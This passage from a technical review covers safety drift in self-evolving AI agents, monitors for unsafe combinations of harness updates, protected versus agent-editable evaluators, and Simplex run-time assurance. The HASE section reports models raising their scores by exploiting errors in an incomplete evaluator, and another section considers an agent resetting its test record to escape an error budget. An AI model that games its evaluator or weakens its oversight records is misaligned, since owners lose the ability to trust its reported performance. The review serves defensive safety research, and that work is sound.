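| Weights of a 7-billion-parameter model | Safe responses | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |

An instruction worked much better when the danger came from outside the agent. When Qwen3-235B was told to assess the safety of software projects first, it rejected 69.0% of those containing hidden malicious code, up from 7.28%. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool that an agent writes for itself and checking it again before reuse, but they did not test this.

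### Later experiments on memory and skills

Longer prompts can also change a model's behaviour, so SE-Agent's loss of refusals might have had little to do with what its memories contained. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that collected experience only from harmless web and household tasks. It measured how often the agents then carried out harmful instructions, across seven models and three benchmarks. The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 17% to 23% on one web benchmark and from 30.1% to 39.0% on household tasks.

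The control condition used extra system instructions of the same length in place of the experience. In ten comparisons, the rate stayed within 3.3 points of its starting value, so the content of the memories caused most of the increase. The memories described how to complete tasks but never when to refuse them. Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents less safe.

Some of the increase reflects greater ability rather than greater willingness. Zhao and colleagues examined the cases that had changed from safe to unsafe. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, and at most 17% of the web cases, the memory had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it finish a task it had previously failed. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused more harmless requests too.

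Other experiments found similar effects with different models and methods. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), the refusal rates of models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families fell by about 25 percentage points over 500 steps of self-training. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), unsafe answers fell substantially when the researchers removed a memory they had built to represent earlier changes.

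*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) follows stored skills from writing to reuse. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved one, and 15 caused harm in a new session. Some of the tasks were malicious, so the drift was not purely accidental. An unsafe skill does no harm until the agent retrieves and reuses it, so a test soon after adoption may miss it.

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object in *SEABench* that Shao and colleagues compared overall safety before and after a series of changes without tracing particular failures to particular updates. *SEABench* pairs each changing agent with a copy that cannot change, and both work as personal assistants for a fictional user. After five ordinary tasks, the researchers freeze the changing agent and give both agents five safety tests. For example, an assistant might learn from one task to give complete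 information, and then reveal access details to someone who doesn't need them.

Das and colleagues used Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The changing agents completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison, but in every comparison they had safety failures that a language-model judge traced to earlier updates. These results show that such failures exist but not how common they are, because the researchers kept tests that the unchanging agent passed and revised them to find ones that the changing agent failed. Even if two agents were identical and sometimes misbehaved at random, one would pass some tests that the other failed, so the causal claim depends heavily on the judge.

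### Putting safety into the acceptance rule

Agents can also become safer by changing themselves if the acceptance rule measures safety. In *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a language model studies an agent's failures and edits the agent's system prompt, safety rules, safety memory and tool permissions. The scoring method stays fixed. An edited version replaces the current one only if it scores higher on safety and no lower on ordinary tasks.

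After 20 rounds on 15 tasks, Qu and colleagues tested the best version on 185 other tasks. The attack success rate fell from 8.6% to 5.5%, and the rate of unsafe behaviour without an attack fell from 25.7% to 19.8%. Under attack, the agent completed 47.6% of its tasks, up from 33.5%. GPT-5.5 proposed the changes and judged these results, so the scores could be biased towards its own edits. But on a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4o, the harm score also fell, from 19.8% to 9.8%.

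The owners still have to know which properties to measure, and each extra test makes a good candidate less likely to pass them all. Suppose a good candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests. Its chance of passing all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

Ordinary abilities can also erode. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) let models edit the harness they ran on. A new version had to run and stay within a limit on added code, but did not have to score better. In its last update, GPT-5.6 Sol added a rule that made one category of tasks on GAIA2, a benchmark for assistants, impossible to complete. Its GAIA2 score fell from 47% to 38% over two updates.

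Before that update, the model had seen results from 20 older tasks, four from each of five benchmarks, but none from the affected category. This could easily happen by chance. If a category makes up a fifth of a benchmark, four random tasks from that benchmark will all miss it 41% of the time.

To save space, GPT-5.6 Luna's harness deleted older parts of the conversation, sometimes including the user's request. Runs became longer because the model had lost information it needed. Luna misinterpreted the longer runs as pointless repetition and made the problem worse by cutting the limit on retained conversation from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three updates. The average score ended 9.23 points below that of the original 49-line harness.

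### Changes that are safe only separately

Even a test that measures the right property can miss a problem that needs two changes to appear. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, illustrate this with an agent whose rules let members of an authorised group access its stored bank accounts. One update to the agent's prompt adds Bob to the group, and one update to its memory adds a bank account. There are four possible configurations:

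| Bob added to the group? | Account added to memory? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Bob has no access |
| Yes | No | Bob is authorised, but the account isn't available |
| No | Yes | The account is available, but Bob isn't authorised |
| Yes | Yes | Bob can access the account |

Zhang and colleagues ran the same four-way comparison on real updates. They used existing methods to generate changes to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, without trying to make any change harmful. A pair of changes was eligible only if the original agent was safe and if, with either change alone, the agent was still safe and able to do its task. If the agent did something unsafe with both changes, the researchers checked its actions for evidence that the combination was responsible.

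| Benchmark | Pairs tested | Eligible pairs | Unsafe together | Share of eligible pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.01% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.18% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.53% |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages don't estimate how often such failures happen in practice. The AgentDojo pairs came from 60 versions of one refund calculation, and every pair included the same tool update, so the 22 failures are closely related. With only 11 eligible pairs on Agent-SafetyBench, the true rate there could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. All the experiments used one model, Qwen3-32B, and another model might handle the same combinations differently.

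Some failures occurred only when three changes were combined. The researchers tested all eight configurations of each trio and counted a failure only if the other seven were safe. They found 15 such failures among 138 eligible trios on AgentDojo and 3 among 578 on Agent Security Bench, all of which would have been missed by testing every pair.

Each candidate normally runs with earlier changes already in place, so its tests can reveal a problem caused by the combination, but only if a test task uses both changes. If no test asks the agent to open an account for Bob, the agent can pass with both updates installed.

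### Checking combinations while the agent runs

Testing every combination beforehand soon becomes impractical. If an agent has $n$ items in each of three components, the number of ways to combine items from two or three components, taking at most one from each, is

$$3n^2+n^3.$$

Ten items per component give 1,300 combinations, and a hundred give 1,030,000. When each component has a hundred items, adding one more to any of them creates another 10,200 combinations. Several memories may also interact, so any subset could be a problem. Thirty items have more than a billion subsets, and each might need testing on many tasks.

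Zhang and colleagues' monitor instead keeps a map of combinations that might matter. When the agent adds or changes an item, the monitor proposes combinations of it with nearby items on the map, and a small language model, Qwen3-8B, removes those that seem implausible. The monitor also tracks which items are influencing the agent's current decision. Once these include every item in a listed combination, a safety checker examines the proposed action and can block it. In the example, the check would happen when the agent was about to open the account for Bob.

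The table compares this monitor with other methods on the 157 eligible AgentDojo pairs. HarnessLens tests only the behaviour that a change seems likely to affect.

| Method | Unsafe combinations left | Extra time per task |
|---|---:|---:|
| No safety method | 22 | – |
| Check every action | 1 | 103.9 seconds |
| Test the whole harness after each change, as Qu and colleagues do | 6 | 77.1 seconds |
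| HarnessLens | 8 | 33.8 seconds |
| Monitor listed combinations | 2 | 32.5 seconds |

On the other two benchmarks, the monitor missed 0 of 2 failures and 1 of 19. It called the safety checker for 20.1% to 33.6% of actions, which accounts for most of the time it saved compared with checking every action.

The monitor can't catch a combination that is missing from its map. It also lists only combinations across different components, so two memories that are dangerous together would not trigger a check by themselves. When the monitor searched less far around each new item, four failures remained on AgentDojo instead of two. Searching farther also left two failures, and raised the extra time to 49.7 seconds.

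Even when the monitor calls the safety checker at the right moment, the checker may make the wrong decision. On AgentDojo, one failure remained even when the checker reviewed every action. In these experiments, the checker used each benchmark's own definition of unsafe behaviour. The owners of a real agent would have to write their own definition, and a harm they didn't anticipate could pass both the acceptance test and the monitor.

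### When the test itself changes

Suppose the warehouse first judges its carts by the share of jobs they complete, and later by the number of jobs they complete per hour. It has three versions of the software:

| Version | Share of jobs completed | Jobs completed per hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 90% | 12 |
| B | 92% | 10 |
| C | 88% | 11 |

B replaces A under the first test, and C replaces B under the second. Both decisions are correct, so more data would not have changed them, but C is worse than A on both measures.

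This is why Wu and colleagues' guarantee for a series of replacements requires the measure to stay the same. They put the evaluator, access to the test data, the statistical test and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that candidates can't change or bypass. A certificate issued under the old rule shows that a candidate did better on the old measure, but not that a new evaluator is sound, so a change to the protected layer needs its own justification.

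The record of past tests also needs protection. If an agent could reset the count, it would get a new error budget each time, and the total risk of a false adoption would have no limit. Wu and colleagues therefore require the record to survive software restarts.

Su's framework offers no such protection, because its verification module can be replaced. The risk is greatest when the agent writes its own tests. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists as a known failure that a revised system can do better on tests it wrote but worse under a protected evaluation.

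If the owners keep the old test and add a requirement, the chance of a false adoption on the old measure can't rise, because every candidate that passes must still pass the old test. Removing or loosening a requirement gives no such assurance. The warehouse could add a limit on blocking the fire door, but it would also have to check the incumbent, which was never tested against that limit.

### Letting an agent repair its evaluator

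A protected evaluator can contain mistakes, and an agent that keeps optimising against it will keep benefiting from them. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, let an agent repair some of these mistakes. In their system, HASE, a local evaluator that the agent can edit scores its work during training. An outside evaluator, which the agent cannot edit, checks selected solutions at the end of each training phase. The researchers assume the outside evaluator is always right.

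The agent may change the local evaluator only after the local and outside evaluators disagree. HASE saves each disagreement as a test case. It accepts an edit only if the edited evaluator agrees with the outside one on more of these cases, still handles other required cases correctly, and keeps the same interface. The agent earns a reward for improving agreement, but none for editing the evaluator when there is no disagreement.

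Luo and colleagues tried this on two geometry problems, starting with deliberately incomplete evaluators. In both, the model raised its local score by exploiting errors in the evaluator. In the first problem, packing circles into a square, the local score reached 35.46 while the outside evaluator gave 0. After one repair, both evaluators gave a valid solution the same score, 2.607. A later solution exposed another error, and after a second repair the model reached 2.636, matching the best result from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms.

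The second repair was necessary because, as Luo and colleagues point out, agreement on known cases doesn't show that an evaluator is right about new ones. The system may also never look for some mistakes. For instance, if it sends only high-scoring solutions to the outside evaluator, it won't discover good solutions that the local evaluator wrongly rejects.

The case for a protected evaluator is that its guarantees are clear and an agent can't gain anything by weakening it. Xu's safeguards follow the same principle. They include a fixed interface for running the agent, isolated test environments and a scan for cheating, all outside the code the agent can edit. The drawback is that people have to find and correct the evaluator's mistakes, and the agent may exploit those mistakes until they do.

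HASE can correct an evaluator sooner, and its local evaluator can score many attempts without calling the outside one. But it needs an outside evaluator that is reliable and available often enough to reveal errors. In geometry, a program can check a solution exactly. In the warehouse, the agent might edit a simulator whenever the simulator's predictions disagreed with real deliveries, but accidents are rare, so they would provide few disagreements to learn from. Luo and colleagues kept the evaluator fixed in their other two experiments. One used simple label matching, which needed no repair, and the other used a financial simulation of the kind they consider too complex or risky to repair automatically.

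An agent could combine the two approaches by repairing the evaluator it uses to search for candidates, while a protected test decides which candidates enter service. This would keep Wu and colleagues' guarantee, because their theorem allows any method of proposing candidates. It would not prevent all the effects of a faulty local evaluator. HASE also trains the model's weights on the local score, so the model had already learned from each error by the time the outside evaluator exposed it.

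## How can trusted code take over when the learned procedure is about to fail?

A bad replacement can get through the proofs and tests done before it enters service. Control engineers therefore add a safeguard that works while the machine is running, called run-time assurance. A complicated controller stays in charge until waiting any longer could leave a simpler one unable to prevent an accident, and then the simpler one takes over.

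*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a May 2016 case in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up. The system needed data on where the aircraft was heading, but not on why the pilot had stopped flying it, so the same method can protect a machine from a faulty neural network.

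### The Simplex architecture

Seto, Sha and colleagues developed the best-known form of run-time assurance, the Simplex architecture, in the late 1990s. It was originally meant to let engineers try out complex new controllers on safety-critical machines and upgrade control software while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025).

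A Simplex system has two controllers and a monitor. The learned controller normally runs the machine and needs no verification. The trusted controller is simpler, and engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over in time. The monitor checks the machine at regular intervals and switches to the trusted controller if the next check could be too late. Engineers usually call these parts the advanced controller, the baseline controller and the decision module.

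"In time" means while the machine is still in a recoverable state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, define the set of recoverable states by two conditions:

- Every state in the set satisfies all the safety constraints.
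- If the trusted controller starts in the set, the machine stays in the set from then on.

The safety proof begins with the machine in a recoverable state. The learned controller keeps control only if the machine will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, whatever happens before then. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over and, by the second condition, keeps the machine in a recoverable state. The machine therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

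This proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller works. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers can therefore change the controller without repeating the safety verification. This is a large advantage for a system that replaces its procedures often, since every candidate has the same protection. But the protection covers only the constraints that the monitor checks, so each candidate still needs separate tests of usefulness.

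### How much room a cart needs

Suppose a warehouse cart is travelling at 2 metres per second towards a shelf. It can accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared and brake at up to 2. The trusted controller brakes as hard as possible until the cart stops, and the monitor checks the cart every 0.1 seconds.

If the brakes act immediately, the earlier formula gives a stopping distance of $v^2/(2b)$ for speed $v$ and braking deceleration $b$. The cart's state is recoverable if the free distance ahead is greater than that. At 2 metres per second, the stopping distance is 1 metre. As the cart brakes, the free distance and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant and the state remains recoverable.

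The monitor can't wait until only 1 metre is left, because the learned controller might accelerate before the next check. In the worst case, the cart travels

$$2\times0.1+\tfrac12\times1\times0.1^2=0.205\text{ m}$$

in that time and reaches 2.1 metres per second. It then needs

$$\frac{2.1^2}{2\times2}=1.1025\text{ m}$$

to stop. The learned controller may therefore keep control only if the cart has at least 1.31 metres free.

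This rule assumes the learned controller will give the worst possible command. If the monitor receives the next command before the cart carries it out, it can simulate that command instead. When the command is to hold a steady speed, the cart needs only 1.2 metres to stop, with 0.2 metres covered before the next check and 1 metre covered while braking. The learned controller can then drive the cart closer to the shelf, as long as the cart isn't accelerating.

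### Giving control back and retraining

In the original design, a learned controller that proposed an unrecoverable action stayed off until a person switched it back on. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a rule for automatically returning control to the learned controller and a way to retrain it while it is off.

One of their case studies was a simulated rover, with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, that drove to a target among 12 obstacles. Its trusted controller braked to a stop, turned to a safe direction and drove on. At top speed, the rover had to keep at least 0.41 metres from the nearest obstacle: 0.2 metres for braking, 0.2 metres of clearance and 0.01 metres for gaps between its sensors. The learned controller got control back only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover could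 cover in five time steps. With a single threshold, a rover near the boundary might switch controllers at almost every step.

While the trusted controller drove, a retraining program recorded what the learned controller would have done. It simulated each action for one step, heavily penalized the unrecoverable ones, and updated the network. The trusted controller had to take over in 456 of 10,000 trips, which led to about 71,000 updates. The researchers then ran different versions of the network from the same 1,000 starting positions, without Simplex.

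| Version of the network | Proposed an unrecoverable action | Reached the target | Ran out of time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before retraining | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| After 20,000 updates | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| After 50,000 updates | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| After 71,000 updates | 8 | 970 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates improved the network more than another 3 million samples of ordinary training did. They concentrated on the kinds of situation in which the rover had got into trouble. However, the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the tests didn't measure how well the gains would carry over to a new layout.

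Each update also deploys a new version of the network without an acceptance test. Simplex prevents collisions during these updates but doesn't stop performance from drifting. After 20,000 updates, the rover ran out of time more often than before retraining, and its average reward was slightly lower. If retraining had stopped there, the rover might have remained slower than before.

The second case study was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. A controller can't remove insulin after giving too much, so the trusted controller can only turn the pump off. A state is recoverable if the patient's blood sugar will stay above the dangerous level with the pump off. The researchers deliberately started with a poorly trained network. The trusted controller took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In tests without Simplex from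 1,000 starting states, the original network always reached an unrecoverable state and the retrained one never did.

Neural Simplex also showed that a safeguard can hide mistakes from the learner. In an experiment with a simulated inverted pendulum, some networks had every unrecoverable action replaced with a safe one during training and learned only from the replacement. When these networks were tested without the safeguard, all 1,000 runs ended in an unrecoverable action. Networks that learned from their own unrecoverable actions, with a penalty, proposed none. A cart's owners should therefore keep the commands that the monitor blocked as well as those the cart carried out.

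### Checking a plan instead of proving a controller

The original Simplex architecture needs a proof that the trusted controller is safe. Stopping is easy to analyse, but it isn't an option for an aircraft in flight, and the best available backup may be too complicated for a proof. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the proof with checks while the machine runs. At each step:

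1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A backup planner writes a plan that begins with this command and ends in a state where the machine can remain safely for ever.
3. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, it replaces the one in storage. If not, the old plan stays.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest for the next step.

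For the cart, a plan might be "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a stop and stay there". If the cart were moving at 2 metres per second with 1.25 metres free ahead, this plan would end in a collision, so the monitor would reject it and the cart would follow the previous step's plan, which was to brake.

The machine always has a safe plan, provided it starts with one and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. Each step either replaces the current safe plan with another or carries out the next part of it. The backup planner can make mistakes or crash without endangering the machine. Safety depends on the monitor and its model of how the machine moves.

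Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues tested this on simulated groups of F-16s flying towards each other from points around a circle. Their backup planner used neural networks based on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system described earlier. Most analysis of that system has covered only two aircraft, so its advice might fail in larger groups. The table gives the smallest distance between any two aircraft, which the monitor required to be at least 1,500 feet.

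| Aircraft | Following the networks directly | With Black-Box Simplex |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

Both methods kept four aircraft safe, but Black-Box Simplex let them fly closer to their intended routes. Keeping aircraft farther apart isn't necessarily better, because a safeguard that intervenes more than necessary loses some of the learned controller's performance.

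In another test, simulated robots crossed a circle. The monitor rejected new plans ten times, and the robots used stored plans instead. All 12 robots still reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required 1.7.

### Controllers that depend on each other

A machine often has several controllers, and giving each its own fallback may not be enough. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a simulated rover that must never run out of power. A mission planner chooses where the rover goes, and a navigation controller drives it there.

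When the rover's battery gets low, the planner falls back to returning to the last charging station. This is safe only if the return trip uses no more energy than the planner's estimate. The ordinary navigation controller doesn't guarantee this, since it might take a longer route. A separate backtracking controller follows the rover's own path in reverse, so engineers can put a limit on its energy use. Navigation must therefore switch to the backtracking controller whenever the planner switches to its fallback.

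The researchers write these dependencies as contracts. A contract lists what a component assumes about the others and what it guarantees if those assumptions are true. For example, the planner might guarantee that the battery never runs out as long as the return trip uses no more energy than the trip out. If navigation guarantees that limit, the two guarantees together prove that the battery never runs out. Engineers can then work out the planner's switching rule without analysing how navigation works internally.

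In this example, the rover turns back once its charge is no more than the sum of four amounts:

- the energy it has used since the last station;
- 1.524 units to turn round;
- 2.032 units for the most it could use before the planner's next check;
- another 2.032 units to get back from wherever that takes it.

In the simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 of its 100 units of energy and reached the station with 0.07. This is very efficient, but it relies on the return trip following the outward path exactly and using no more energy. If the return had used 0.3% more energy, the battery would have run out. The contract has a term for such errors, but the researchers set it to zero.

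Contracts also avoid having to analyse every combination of controllers. Ten components that can each be in normal or fallback mode have $2^{10}=1,024$ combinations. However, the contract method requires the whole system to be safe if every component switches to its fallback at once.

Machines that share a space depend on each other in the same way. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture*, each robot has its own monitor and can see only its neighbours. The design splits the safety requirement for each pair equally between the two robots, so neither needs to know what the other will do next. In a simple version with two carts driving towards each other, each would have to be able to stop within its own half of the gap. At 2 metres per second, each cart needs 1.31 metres, so they would need 2.62 metres between them.

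### Slow monitors and wrong models

The 1.31-metre rule depends on how often the monitor checks and how well the cart brakes. The table shows the results of the same calculation for slower checks and for a wet floor that halves the braking deceleration.

| Time between checks | Room needed on a dry floor | Room needed on a wet floor |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 seconds | 1.31 m | 2.41 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 2.69 m | 4.25 m |
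| 1 second | 4.75 m | 7.00 m |

A monitor that took a second to respond, perhaps because it called a language model, would need more than three times as much room as the fast one. In a warehouse with narrow aisles, the trusted controller might then be in charge most of the time.

The learned controller can also fail by responding too late. Nesti and colleagues used a neural network to keep a real pendulum upright, which required a new command every 4 milliseconds. The complete cycle, including the network's calculation and communication, took 0.29 to 3.98 milliseconds in 10,000 measurements, so the slowest barely met the deadline. Their monitor treats a missing command as a failure and switches to the trusted controller. The monitor and trusted controller run in a separate virtual machine with reserved computing resources, so a crash in the network's software doesn't stop them.

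Time pressure can also lead engineers to simplify the monitor. To guarantee safety, Nesti and colleagues' monitor should predict where the pendulum will be after the next command. They left out this prediction because time and computing power were limited and their estimate of the recoverable states was cautious. In their experiments, the pendulum never went straight from a state inside the estimate to an unrecoverable one, but this doesn't prove that it can't.

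When a check is late, Black-Box Simplex falls back on the stored plan. This keeps the machine safe, but if checks are often late, the learned controller will rarely control it. On a laptop, the F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Simulating a minute of flight for 15 aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds, but the system chooses a new command every two seconds. Simulating them in parallel could reduce the time to just over one second.

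A wrong model is more dangerous than a slow monitor because it can make an unrecoverable state look recoverable. If the monitor uses the 1.31-metre rule on a wet floor, the cart can still be moving at about 1.5 metres per second when it hits the shelf. The rule also assumes the obstacle is stationary. A person walking towards the cart at 1.5 metres per second would cover another 1.7 metres before the cart stopped.

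Engineers can allow for some errors by simulating a range of possibilities. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues did this for seven robots whose positions and speeds were uncertain. The monitor calculated a region containing all of each robot's possible future positions, rather than a single path. The calculation took about 2 milliseconds, partly because the robots followed simple linear equations. Such calculations are much harder for complex machines.

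Allowing for more errors also makes the monitor switch to the trusted controller sooner. The warehouse could always require the 2.41 metres that a wet floor needs, but the trusted controller would then take over too early on dry days. A sensor that detects a wet floor might be a better solution, but the safety proof would then depend on that sensor too.

### What caution cost one robot

Caution can remove most of the benefit of a learned controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Its trusted controller steered towards a point 1 metre ahead and drove at no more than 0.5 metres per second. The researchers ran 1,190,700 simulations to estimate the states from which this controller could recover. It took up to 12.45 seconds to bring the simulated robot back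 to its path, so they required the trusted controller to stay in charge for at least that long after every switch.

The table shows results on a track with sharp corners. The researchers stopped training the "poorly trained" network early to make it unsafe.

| Controller | Greatest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trusted controller alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Learned controller alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
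| Simplex with the learned controller | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Poorly trained controller alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Simplex with the poorly trained controller | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Regulated Pure Pursuit, an existing hand-written controller | 0.734 m | 0.949 m/s |

Simplex kept both learned controllers within the limit, but the robot was hardly any faster than with the trusted controller alone. The long waiting time probably explains much of this. In 12.45 seconds at 0.5 metres per second, the robot travels about 6.2 metres. The straight sections were only 7.5 to 10 metres long, so the trusted controller would still be in control for most of the way to the next corner.

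An existing hand-written controller had no safety monitor, but it was almost twice as fast and also stayed within 1 metre in these tests, so the learned controller was not worth the effort on this track. On a gently curving track, the learned controller was in control almost all the time and averaged 0.543 metres per second, compared with 0.498 for the trusted controller.

The researchers' simulations had also predicted that the robot would stay within 0.681 metres of its path after the trusted controller took over. The actual maximum was 0.936 metres, because the corners put the robot in situations the simulations hadn't covered. It stayed within the 1-metre limit, but by a much smaller margin than predicted.

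### Can switching make a stable system unstable?

A machine can become unstable when it switches between two controllers, even if each controller is stable on its own. Control engineers study this with a Lyapunov function, which gives every state a number similar to energy. The number is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and keeps falling while the controller runs. If engineers can find one for a linear controller, the machine settles at the target.

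Let $x$ be the cart's distance from its intended line and $y$ a scaled measure of its heading, so the target is $x=y=0$. The two steering controllers below are adapted from a well-known example by the control theorist Michael Branicky. The dots mean rates of change.

$$\text{A:}\quad \dot x=-0.1x+y,\qquad \dot y=-10x-0.1y$$

$$\text{B:}\quad \dot x=-0.1x+10y,\qquad \dot y=-x-0.1y$$

Controller A has the Lyapunov function $V_A=10x^2+y^2$. Its rate of change is

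$$20x(-0.1x+y)+2y(-10x-0.1y)=-0.2V_A,$$

so it falls at a rate of 0.2 per second. In the same way, $V_B=x^2+10y^2$ falls at 0.2 per second under controller B. Each controller alone makes the cart swing from side to side with smaller and smaller swings.

If the cart starts at $x=1$, $y=0$ under controller A, it reaches $x=0$, $y=-3.01$ after half a second. The monitor then switches to B, and half a second later the cart is at $x=-9.05$, $y=0$. If the monitor keeps switching every time $x$ or $y$ reaches zero, the deviation is about 82 times its original size after two seconds.

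This happens because the Lyapunov value rises more at each switch than the active controller reduces it before the next one. The two functions measure the same state differently, so at the first switch $V_A$ is 9.05 but $V_B$ is 90.5. Controller B then reduces $V_B$ by only about 9% before the next switch, when changing functions raises the value tenfold again.

Waiting longer between switches solves the problem. Suppose the function can grow by a factor of at most $\mu$ at each switch and decays at a rate of $\lambda$ in between. After $N$ switches in time $t$,

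$$V(t)\le \mu^N e^{-\lambda t}V(0).$$

If the switches are on average $\tau$ seconds apart, $N$ is about $t/\tau$, and the right-hand side becomes $e^{(\ln\mu/\tau-\lambda)t}V(0)$. This shrinks to zero if

$$\tau>\frac{\ln\mu}{\lambda}.$$

Engineers call $\tau$ the average dwell time. If the function can grow fourfold at a switch and decays at 0.5 per second, the switches must be more than $\ln4/0.5=2.77$ seconds apart on average. A few can be closer together if others are farther apart. For controllers A and B, the average must be more than $\ln10/0.2=11.5$ seconds. If both controllers have the same Lyapunov function, $\mu$ is 1 and the monitor can switch at any rate.

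The condition guarantees stability, but a system that doesn't meet it may still be stable. With controllers A and B, reversing every switch would reduce the deviation to less than a third of its previous value every half-second. A waiting time based on the worst case can therefore be much longer than necessary, as it may have been for the delivery robot. Jäger and colleagues suggest that an average dwell time, with stricter monitoring, would allow more frequent switching than their fixed dwell time of 12.45 seconds.

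The formula also needs a decay rate for both controllers, and engineers usually don't have one for a neural network. A Simplex system can avoid this by limiting how far the learned controller may push the machine. Nesti and colleagues calculated an index that is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of their estimated recoverable region. The trusted controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control when it falls below 0.1.

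If the index falls steadily under the trusted controller, it can never go far above 1, whatever the network does. But a bad network could push it up again after every return. The pendulum would then be safe, but it would keep swinging forever and so would not be stable in the stronger sense of settling at its target.

### Recoverable states for language-model agents

A cart is "recoverable" if it has enough room to brake, but it is often unclear what the word means for an agent that works with documents, databases and people. Suppose an agent is moving a company's orders from an old database to a new one, and a monitor stops it halfway. The orders are now split between the two databases, and customers are still placing new ones. Stopping there may not be safe, and there may be no trusted procedure for finishing or undoing the job.

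The recovery functions in Su's framework start only after a failure, so they can't replace a Simplex monitor, which has to act before the damage happens.

In some software tasks, a recoverable state is easy to define. If a coding agent works on a temporary copy of a program and can't access anything else, the trusted procedure can recover by deleting the copy. Every state is recoverable until the agent changes the real program or sends something out, so the monitor needs to check only those actions. Black-Box Simplex suggests how to extend this to other jobs. Before the agent takes an irreversible action, the harness could require and check a plan for ending the job acceptably from the resulting state. For the database, it might require a tested program that can merge the two sets of orders.

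Such a check needs a reliable prediction of what the action will do. Physics predicts a cart's motion well, but a shell command's effects can depend on thousands of files, and an email's effect depends on who reads it. However, a software agent can often wait for the check. A monitor that takes ten seconds may only slow the agent down, unless other people or programs change the same data in the meantime.

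For robots and vehicles that use language models and similar large models, Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex layer in which recoverability keeps its physical meaning. The large model would help turn sensor data into an explicit list of objects, positions and relationships, rather than control the machine directly. Other software could check the list against safety rules, and a verified controller would take over if the machine was about to break one. This is a research agenda, not a tested system. Because the monitor would depend on the list, an unrecoverable state may look safe if, for example, a pedestrian is missing from it. Zheng and colleagues therefore want components to report "unknown" when their output is uncertain, so that the rest of the system can respond.

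Other agents have a fallback but no defined set of states from which it can recover. Fan and Lan describe GraSP, which checks the skills an agent uses and makes a limited number of repairs if one fails. If the repairs don't work, the agent makes a new plan or returns to ReAct, a loop in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. This gives the agent another chance to finish its task, but ReAct is not a trusted controller in the Simplex sense, because nobody has shown which states it will succeed from.

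Switching can also cause trouble in software. For example, a learned procedure might sort a company's files by customer and the hand-written fallback might sort them by date. Either would finish the job alone, but they will undo each other's work if the harness keeps switching between them. Calculating a dwell time for this job would require something like a Lyapunov function and a decay rate. The harness could instead let the fallback finish sorting before it returns control to the learned procedure.

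## What can a rollback undo?

The fallbacks described so far have to act before damage occurs. If nobody notices a fault until later, the owners can still reinstall an earlier version, but the faulty one will already have been at work. A rollback might have to restore the agent's code or weights and its stored state (memory, data files and learned skills), and reverse its effects in the world, such as messages sent and money paid. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) represent a robot's procedures as programs because people can save and reinstate versions of a program, but they warn that the robot's actions may be irreversible.

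### A rollback on the warehouse cart

Suppose the cart's software keeps a data file and also orders replacements for broken pallets.

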